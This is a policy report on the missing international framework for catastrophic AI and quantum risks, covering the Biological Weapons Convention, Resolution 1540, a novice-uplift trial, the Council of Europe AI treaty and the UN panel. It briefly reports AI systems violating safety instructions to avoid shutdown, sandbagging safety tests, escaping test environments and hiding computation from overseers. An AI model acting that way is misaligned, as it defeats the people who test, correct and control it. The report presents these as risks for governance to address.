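# The Missing International Framework for Catastrophic Risks from Advanced AI and Quantum Systems

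## What the risks are and what a common framework would have to do

A small number of states and companies are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology that could cause harm on a national or global scale. No single international agreement covers that harm, though older weapons treaties, regional and national laws, company promises, export controls and technical standards each cover part of it. A unified framework would be one agreed set of rules and institutions covering the main catastrophic risks and the states and companies able to cause them.

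Calls for such a framework grew stronger in 2026. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and he called for the most capable systems to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, argued for a global agreement on the grounds that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). Britain plans to seek a global compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies, according to *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

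### Advanced AI and quantum computers

An AI system infers from the data it receives how to produce an output, such as a prediction, a text or an action. A modern AI model learns its rules from examples, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), layers of simple calculating units process a very large set of examples, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called weights. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing computer code to summarising research, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. An AI agent plans and uses tools to reach a goal, often with little supervision. "Advanced AI" means frontier models and the agents that developers build on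 them.

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Few firms can afford this much compute. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. The finished model, however, is a file of numbers. If the developer publishes that file, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it. Much of the difficulty of governing AI arises because a frontier model takes large, visible machinery to make but almost none to copy.

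Quantum systems are computers, sensors and communication links that exploit quantum effects, the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales. The computers matter most here. An ordinary computer stores information as bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, and a quantum program manipulates these combinations so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones become likely. This helps only with certain problems. To find one entry in an unsorted list of a million, an ordinary computer may need a million look-ups and a quantum computer about a thousand, because the number of steps grows only with the square root of the list's length. On a few problems, the gain over the best known ordinary method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. One is factoring very large numbers, and RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, depends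 on this being too hard to do.

### Catastrophic risk and the routes to it

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large or irreversible that a society cannot learn from it by trial and error. Aviation became safe largely because investigators found the causes of crashes and regulators changed the rules. That method fails when the first disaster kills millions or shuts down a country's power supply for months. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the scale of such harm roughly as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risk is narrower and covers only threats to humanity's entire long-term future.

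Such harm can come from misuse, from an accident, or from an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system fails at its task. The United Nations panel gives a small but alarming case from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An AI system that acts against its developers' wishes may work very well, but towards something they did not want. The panel also reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

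Bengio and colleagues divide the risks differently, grouping unreliable systems and loss of control under "malfunctions" and adding systemic risks such as job losses. Chin surveys more than a dozen classification schemes and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Separating misuse, accidents and loss of control is useful because they need different remedies. Companies can guard against misuse by checking who their customers are and protecting their models from theft. Investigating failures and holding someone responsible for them helps prevent accidents. These measures do little about a capable system that hides what it is doing. For that, developers need tests and oversight that work even when the system behaves differently under observation. An agreement designed for one of these risks may therefore fail to address the others.

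### The dangers that officials and scientists name

Almost every list of risks includes biological and chemical weapons. A frontier model could give an untrained person help that once required a team of specialists, for instance by explaining why a step in a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on technology and security, cites evidence that non-experts with advanced models can write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. To turn a protocol into a weapon, a person must still obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how far these physical obstacles still hold people back. The United Nations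 panel says it cannot yet draw a confident conclusion about the extent of the danger.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In the spring of 2026 a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash a machine remotely by sending two malformed packets. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The United Nations panel cites both cases. Both were defensive, but attackers could use the same kind of discovery to break into systems. The danger would become catastrophic if many such attacks hit hospitals, banks or power grids at once. Smaller attacks are already happening. In the days before Metreweli's speech, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an "AI-enabled" attack had hit the Department for Work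 and Pensions, some of whose services were still offline a week later, CBS News reported.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It could begin with a model that recognises a safety test and performs worse on purpose, so that its developer releases it believing it lacks a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, but their evidence stopped before December 2025. By July the United Nations panel was writing that cases of agents violating their instructions were accumulating, and that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow them. The likelihood of the worst outcomes remains in dispute, though it is now much harder to deny that the component abilities exist.

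Another risk, which the ICT4Peace Foundation describes, comes from building AI into the early-warning and decision-support systems that nuclear commanders rely on. If such a system misclassified a harmless signal as a missile launch, and its speed had cut the time for a decision from half an hour to a few minutes, the officers on duty would have less chance to discover the error. This could happen without anyone misusing the AI or the AI having an aim of its own.

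The main quantum danger is broken encryption. A large enough quantum computer could work out the keys that protect bank transfers, medical records and state secrets. No such machine exists yet, but a spy can copy encrypted files today and keep them until a machine can open them. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the US National Security Agency (NSA) holds that adversaries are already doing it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which means encryption and digital signatures that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones.

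### How the two technologies touch

Today's frontier AI models train and run on ordinary chips, and an early study gave reasons to expect little from combining AI with quantum computing. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, asked whether researchers in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, should study quantum computing. Their answer was mostly no. An ordinary computer could do anything a quantum computer can, given exponentially more time, so they proposed treating a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator". They argued that the hardest problems in alignment still lacked an exact mathematical statement, which a faster machine would not help researchers find. They added that a safety design is unsafe if it works only while the AI cannot get much more computing power.

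They did allow for exceptions, mostly concerning oversight. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it, so a supervisor could see the inputs and outputs of an AI system running on a quantum computer but little in between. There would also be an innocent explanation if such a system hid information, since hidden intermediate states are a normal part of quantum calculation. Sevilla and Moreno also worried that a sudden gain in speed could make some kinds of AI that are harder to understand practical to build. They called their work exploratory and left open how the two fields would affect each other.

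Their conclusion has held up well on its own subject, but the link that has mattered in practice runs the other way, from AI to cryptography. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by one of its models, on some of the mathematical problems behind post-quantum encryption. The attack is not a practical threat at present. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that against the current US standards it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Still, the two dangers can no longer be treated separately. A company that trains AI models may now find a weakness in the world's encryption before any government does, and CBS News points out that thieves could steal such a discovery from it. Rules on what AI developers must test, guard and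 disclose therefore affect encryption too.

### Kinds of agreement and what to ask of them

A binding instrument is a treaty or law that creates legal duties. Declarations, recommendations and pledges are non-binding, though breaking one may damage the reputation of a government or company. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is non-binding. By mid-2025, 58 states supported it, and Schive and Banin, in *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, call it a start but insufficient. Even a binding treaty normally places duties on states, and it applies to companies and criminals through the laws those states then pass and enforce.

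A framework convention sets aims and creates institutions first, and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 followed this pattern, and the Kyoto Protocol added numerical limits on richer countries' emissions five years later. States that disagree on details can still join such a convention early. The drawbacks are delay and a real chance that the protocols are never adopted.

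Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles. With AI, they could count specialised chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a copied model leaves no such trace. Outsiders also depend heavily on the developers. According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data companies choose to share. Schive and Banin concede that fully credible oversight may not be possible and argue for partial systems in the meantime.

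A common framework might contain very little. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a plan for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva in July 2026. It would leave national systems in place and have states agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a collective response. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested at the launch that models count as high-risk from a compute level of 10^26 to 10^27, and that countries develop common standards for testing before release and keep a register of dangerous incidents. Metreweli's overlapping list includes independent tests before release, incident reporting and crisis hotlines, with China among the partners, according to IBTimes UK.

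How much protection a treaty, law or company promise gives depends on what it covers, whom it binds, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, how fast it can adapt, and whether it reaches private and malicious actors. The number of instruments is a poor guide, since the United Nations panel counts over 40 types for AI alone and finds that they rarely include any measurement of their own effect. Coverage and speed also depend on each other, as in the case of Waslekar's threshold. A compute figure is easy to write into an agreement, but Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in ability came increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power while in use. A limit that counts only the initial training would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless someone had the authority to revise it.

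Malicious actors are the hardest group for an international agreement to control because they do not sign it. An agreement can stop them only through the people who supply them with models, materials or computing power. A company that keeps its model on its own machines can refuse a customer or close an account, although the United Nations panel considers even these controls insufficient at present. The panel also judges that a developer has almost no way to limit misuse once a model's weights are public. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before such a model is released.

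## The Biological Weapons Convention and AI-assisted weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons whatever tools their makers use, and nearly every state has joined it. Some opponents of a new agreement on AI misuse argue that the worst weapons it might prevent are already illegal, and for biological weapons they are right. But like most treaties, the convention binds terrorist groups, AI developers and sellers of synthetic DNA only through national laws, and no international inspectors check whether those laws work.

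### What the convention bans

The convention entered into force in 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I bans them from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons, and Article III bans them from helping anyone else obtain them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons.

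Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", if their type or quantity has no justification for peaceful purposes such as medicine. It does not list specific agents. Lawyers call this test a general-purpose criterion, because the purpose decides whether the ban applies. For example, a laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but it may not keep the same bacterium in order to spread it.

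This wording also covers new kinds of weapons. In August 2026 Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the talks on strengthening the convention, pointed delegates to recent reports of AI being used to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva. A state that made such a virus as a weapon would breach Article I as it stands. However, the same criterion makes the ban very hard to check, because an inspector can't tell what a flask's contents are for by looking at them.

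### Why the convention has no inspectors

The convention deliberately omits the word "verification". Britain, which wrote the early drafts, told other governments in 1968 that a fully effective verification system was "beyond the wit of man to devise", according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Verification is difficult because factories make medicines with the same equipment and skills that a weapons programme would need. Counting a state's stocks also proves little, because germs occur in nature and a state could destroy all but one vial and grow the rest again.

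The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 could have an inspectorate in large part because chemicals do not multiply. Its members declare their relevant chemicals and facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons compare the declarations with what they find on site. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium in a similar way.

Britain's 1969 draft proposed some substitutes for inspection, including investigations by the UN Secretary-General of complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union weakened this in their negotiations by having complaints go to the Security Council instead, where they, Britain, France and China could veto an investigation of themselves or their allies. The final text contains four substitutes. Article IV obliges each state to take any national measures needed to prohibit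 and prevent biological weapons on its territory. Article V obliges states to consult one another about problems, Article VI lets them complain to the Security Council, and Article VII promises help to a victim.

In 1997, Cuba sought consultation under the convention after an insect pest badly damaged the potato crop in one of its provinces. It accused the United States of "biological aggression". The members held a formal meeting that reached no verdict, though both governments accepted how it had gone.

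In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaching the convention. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that a consultative meeting that September reached no consensus on whether the charges had merit. In October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint under Article VI, and it asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all its members to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. France, Britain and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*. A resolution needs nine votes, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. Norway abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for good-faith complaints, and its deputy ambassador described the Russian documents as mostly assertions and interpretations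 (Heimerback 2022, in *SC*).

Russia's evidence persuaded almost nobody, so the vote is a poor test of how the Council would treat a serious complaint. A permanent member would still veto a serious complaint against itself or its ally. Only the Council can enforce the convention against a state that breaks it, and it would first have to find a violation. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the convention a "gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet Union continued a vast secret weapons programme for years after it joined, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

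The treaty has probably done more good than this suggests. According to UNIDIR, about 25 states are believed to have had an offensive programme at some point in the past century, and most of those programmes were small and short-lived. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But the restraint so far has been by governments, which have reputations to lose and enemies who can retaliate, whereas a small group that wants mass death may have neither.

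### How Resolution 1540 reaches people who are not states

The UN Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004 with *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The resolution rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose duties on all UN members, including those that never joined the convention. States must not support "non-State actors", meaning any person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also adopt and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons. The laws must cover attempts, accomplices and funders.

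The resolution also requires states to control "related materials", which include equipment and technology. States must account for these items, protect them physically, police their borders and maintain export controls that include checks on end users. The resolution therefore requires prevention as well as punishment, but it leaves each government to decide which measures are "appropriate" or "effective".

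A committee of the Security Council collects reports on what states have done. The first reports were due in October 2004. By March 2026, 185 states had submitted one, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's work. The other eight UN members had still not reported, more than twenty years after the deadline. The reports also contain only what governments write about themselves. In South-East Asia, six of ASEAN's eleven members have passed national export control laws, according to UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026), which presents this as considerable progress. It is, but the resolution has required such controls since it was adopted.

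Many governments lack the money and staff to do more. In an August 2025 report, CBW Events noted that some states may have the right laws but too few resources to enforce them properly. In late 2025, the 1540 Committee described full implementation as "a long-term task". States can ask for help drafting laws or training customs officers, but the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing.

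In March 2026 the committee had only six of its nine experts, and it had no chair because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead each committee. Any committee member can block a proposal from the experts. The United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, while Russia argued that they were being pushed beyond their mandate. By December 2027, the committee must complete a full review of how states carry out the resolution.

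### A small group with a downloaded model

Suppose four people in one country decide to make a biological weapon. They download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and ask it for help. They order synthetic DNA from a company abroad.

The four have legal duties only under their own country's criminal law. If that country has implemented Resolution 1540, they commit a crime long before they have a weapon, because the law must also cover attempts. A friend who knowingly lends them money also commits a crime. If the country has no such law, the police may have to wait until the four commit some other offence.

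Their government has the clearest duties of anyone in the example. Article IV obliges it to prevent biological weapons as well as prohibit them, and UNIDIR calls "prevent" the much more stringent of the two. Neither text specifies how many inspectors, police officers or laboratory licences prevention requires. If the government passed good laws and enforced them reasonably well but failed to notice the four people, it probably has not breached any of its duties.

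The model's developer has almost no duty under either text. Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw assistance to people who seek such weapons, but criminal liability usually depends on whether the helper knew of the crime or intended it. A company that published a general-purpose model knew nothing of these four. The duty to control "related materials" does not clearly apply either. The resolution defines them as items covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on a state's own control list. A state could list certain AI models, but the resolution does not oblige it to. Neither text requires a developer to test a model for biological dangers before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests or report misuse. Such duties have to come from a national AI law or a promise by the company.

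Existing law covers the seller of the DNA more directly, because the seller ships a physical product. The seller's government must have export controls that can stop an order containing material on its national control list, with penalties for violations. But neither the convention nor the resolution requires the seller to compare every order with the genes of dangerous organisms or to identify the customer. Whether it must do so depends on the country it operates from. If that country has no such rule, the customer's government can ask for cooperation but cannot compel the seller.

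The courier might also catch the parcel. According to UNODA's newsletter, the logistics company DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens all shipments, customers and vendors, and that its checks include UN, US and EU sanctions lists. This screening is useful against known smugglers, but four people whom no government has noticed would not be on those lists.

### Whether AI helps a novice

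The missing duties matter more if the model would help the four. Most of the evidence on this comes from written tests, where frontier models now outperform experts on some questions about laboratory work. Such tests are weak evidence of whether a beginner can do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with the largest public trial of its kind.

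The trial enrolled 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The companies' safety classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous requests, were turned off. In that respect the trial resembled the use of a downloaded model, which can also be run without such filters. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

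The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

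Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. On a task that depended on exact genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner would be unlikely to spot.

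The trial cannot show that AI makes no difference. Before it began, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or join the separate steps into one project, so in these respects their work was easier than it would be for the four people in the example. It was harder in that they had to work alone, within eight weeks, and with only four hours of training in how to use AI. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

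The result is fairly reassuring about untrained people using mid-2025 models, but much less so about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise may explain why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers' work. A law aimed only at complete beginners would therefore miss the people AI may help most.

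### The offer of AI verification

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead international work on enforcing the ban on biological weapons and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because in 2001 the United States had ended the last serious attempt at verification by rejecting a draft protocol that states had negotiated through the 1990s. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

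The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and little followed. The White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a long-standing observer of the treaty meetings. In December 2025 the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports under the convention, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not link it to AI. For the four people in the example, though, better DNA screening would matter far more than a system for checking on governments.

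Fluegel reports that biological weapons experts disagree about how useful AI could be for verification, but that none expects it to solve the problem alone. Some increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible because, as Britain said in 1968, an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme. An AI system that analyses scientific papers, trade records or satellite images faces the same difficulty. It might find an unusual laboratory, but someone would still have to establish what it was for. Fluegel nevertheless wanted the members to treat the speech as a political opening and offer Washington projects that use American AI to strengthen the convention in other ways.

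The International Science Council (2025) is more hopeful about verification. Its proposal combines site visits with remote monitoring, including AI analysis of satellite images and portable DNA sequencers, and ranks the methods by how much deterrence they provide for their cost. It would grade each state's compliance on a scale rather than find it guilty or innocent, so that a poor country with weak laws would not appear to be cheating. This partly answers the old objection that inspectors cannot prove a state has no weapons, because they could still make a large secret programme riskier and more expensive. They would be much less likely to find four people in a rented room, because states cannot declare a group they do not know exists.

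### The talks in Geneva

Any such system needs the agreement of the convention's members. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, which put verification back on the agenda after two decades. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the result. It was meant to finish in December 2025 but did not. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

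By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of a final report, according to CBW Events. That figure overstates the progress made, because the agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the whole report passes. Members still disagreed over export restrictions, how far the new bodies should need consensus, and whether verification measures might be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the legal wording, nearly a year after Trump's speech. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention.

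The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun privately discussing a move to another forum, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice.

If agreed, the draft would create a body to advise members on new science, another to help poorer states, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not provide for inspectors. Members would take up the report at their review conference in 2027. Meyer told delegates that they might have to find a way for that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, since they could otherwise be delayed until the next one in 2032.

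## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations dialogue

The two broadest international efforts on AI are a Council of Europe treaty and a United Nations programme with a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. Neither governs catastrophic risk. The treaty protects human rights, excludes defence and has not entered into force. The UN programme produces assessments and discussion but no rules.

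### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). It began work on an AI treaty in 2019 with a feasibility study, and a new committee took over the drafting in 2022. Observer states such as Canada, Japan and Mexico took part in the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe. In May 2024 it adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI.

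The treaty's aim, under Article 1, is for the design, development and use of AI systems to be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The parties, meaning the states and organisations that ratify the treaty, must protect privacy and equality and make sure that someone is accountable for harm. They must also let affected people complain to an authority. For example, a person who loses a welfare payment because of a decision made largely by an AI system should receive enough information to contest it.

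Article 16 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI, in proportion to the severity and likelihood of harm. Where appropriate, a party must require developers to test a system before its first use and again after major changes. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights.

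Mass death would violate the right to life, so a government that has joined the treaty could cite Article 16 to justify requiring companies to test models for biological dangers. But the article does not oblige any government to do so. The treaty does not list dangerous capabilities or set a compute threshold. Its clause on bans concerns particular uses of AI, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous whatever use its developer intended.

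Each party also judges for itself what is appropriate. One country could ban the release of an open-weight model while its neighbour allowed it, and both might be complying with the treaty. The ban would then do little to protect the first country, because anyone could download the model from the second.

### What the treaty leaves out

The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. An AI system that helps nuclear commanders interpret early-warning data would therefore not be subject to the treaty's rules on testing and oversight.

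The treaty does not generally apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use. Frontier models can be dangerous at this stage, since thieves may steal the weights or an AI agent may escape a test environment. The treaty does cover tests that could interfere with human rights, and a government could argue that this includes a sufficiently dangerous experiment. The treaty's closest equivalent to an incident-reporting system is its requirement that parties exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that arise in research.

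The most important gap concerns private companies, which produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks but may choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its choice at any time.

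Norway stated that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. These are the only three declarations on companies so far in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. If all three were bound by the treaty, a developer in Norway would have to follow its rules on risk management and testing, while a developer in Ukraine would be subject to whatever measures the Ukrainian government considered appropriate.

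In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) considers the treaty robust because its principles are flexible and not tied to any one technology. But Hoxtell expects the exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect. The flexibility probably helped win signatures from countries with very different laws. It also lets a government join without placing any specific new duty on a frontier developer.

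### Signatures, ratification and enforcement

By 23 October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, according to Overheid.nl. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Signing expresses support, but a signatory takes on the treaty's full duties only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. Once these conditions are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four governments had ratified it the day after the October count, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

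China, which has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power, can join the treaty only by invitation, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe and did not take part in writing the treaty. It can be invited only after the treaty has entered into force, and every existing party must agree.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay. Parliaments and ministries may need to approve the treaty, check it against existing law and prepare new rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how they carry it out. Meanwhile, they can take credit for having signed. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal of support.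 Signing still has some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to avoid actions that would defeat a treaty's purpose.

If the treaty takes effect, each party will have to report to the conference within two years and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings and help settle disputes, but it is not a court and cannot impose penalties. Each party must also set up an independent domestic body with enough power and money to oversee compliance, so most enforcement would be national. A government that disliked the conference's advice could ignore it, or leave the treaty with about three months' notice.

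The treaty's preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could later add a protocol with stronger rules on dangerous models. Amending the treaty itself would be harder, because every party would have to accept the change.

### The United Nations panel and its report

The UN's scientific panel has members from many more countries, but it cannot make rules. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, created the panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members for three years. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two members are from the United States and two are from China, but all members serve as individuals and may not take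 instructions from governments.

The panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a summary every year. It may give governments evidence relevant to their decisions but may not recommend policies. Its mandate also excludes military AI, and the panel takes this to exclude malicious uses of biological and chemical technology where they concern the military. It could therefore examine the danger from terrorists using an AI model but not from a state's secret weapons laboratory.

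The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write their preliminary report, published on 1 July. They warned, without giving a probability, that the gap between fast-improving AI and weaker methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, summarised the message as no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This claim is weaker than a prediction of disaster but still serious, because society usually expects the maker of an aircraft or a medicine to show in advance that it is safe.

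The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act now may choose the wrong rules because the evidence is poor, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may already have happened. UN News (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch "do not wait". The panel could not recommend a particular law.

The panel found over 40 types of governance instrument, ranging from binding legislation to codes of ethics, technical standards and voluntary promises. Most of the activity is at the company level. Some instruments have no way to measure their results, and others measure only inputs such as money or training programmes. The panel warns that such rules may become symbolic. Hardly anyone has checked whether they work, so governments have little evidence about which instruments would prevent a catastrophe. The panel plans a separate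 brief on how to evaluate them.

### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The meeting was open to all governments, as well as companies, researchers and campaign groups, to discuss international cooperation and share good practice, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it.

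CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the dialogue in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The UN's trade and development agency had found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took no part in the main international discussions on AI. By either attendance count, dozens of these countries must have been represented in Geneva.

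The dialogue's main product was a summary by the co-chairs. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, a lack of skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The summary is a non-binding record of the discussion, so it cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or give any institution the power to inspect one.

Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the co-chairs but finds that the meeting was less inclusive than one would expect from the numbers. Women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role, and governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and draw on the panel's next annual report.

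### Access and limits

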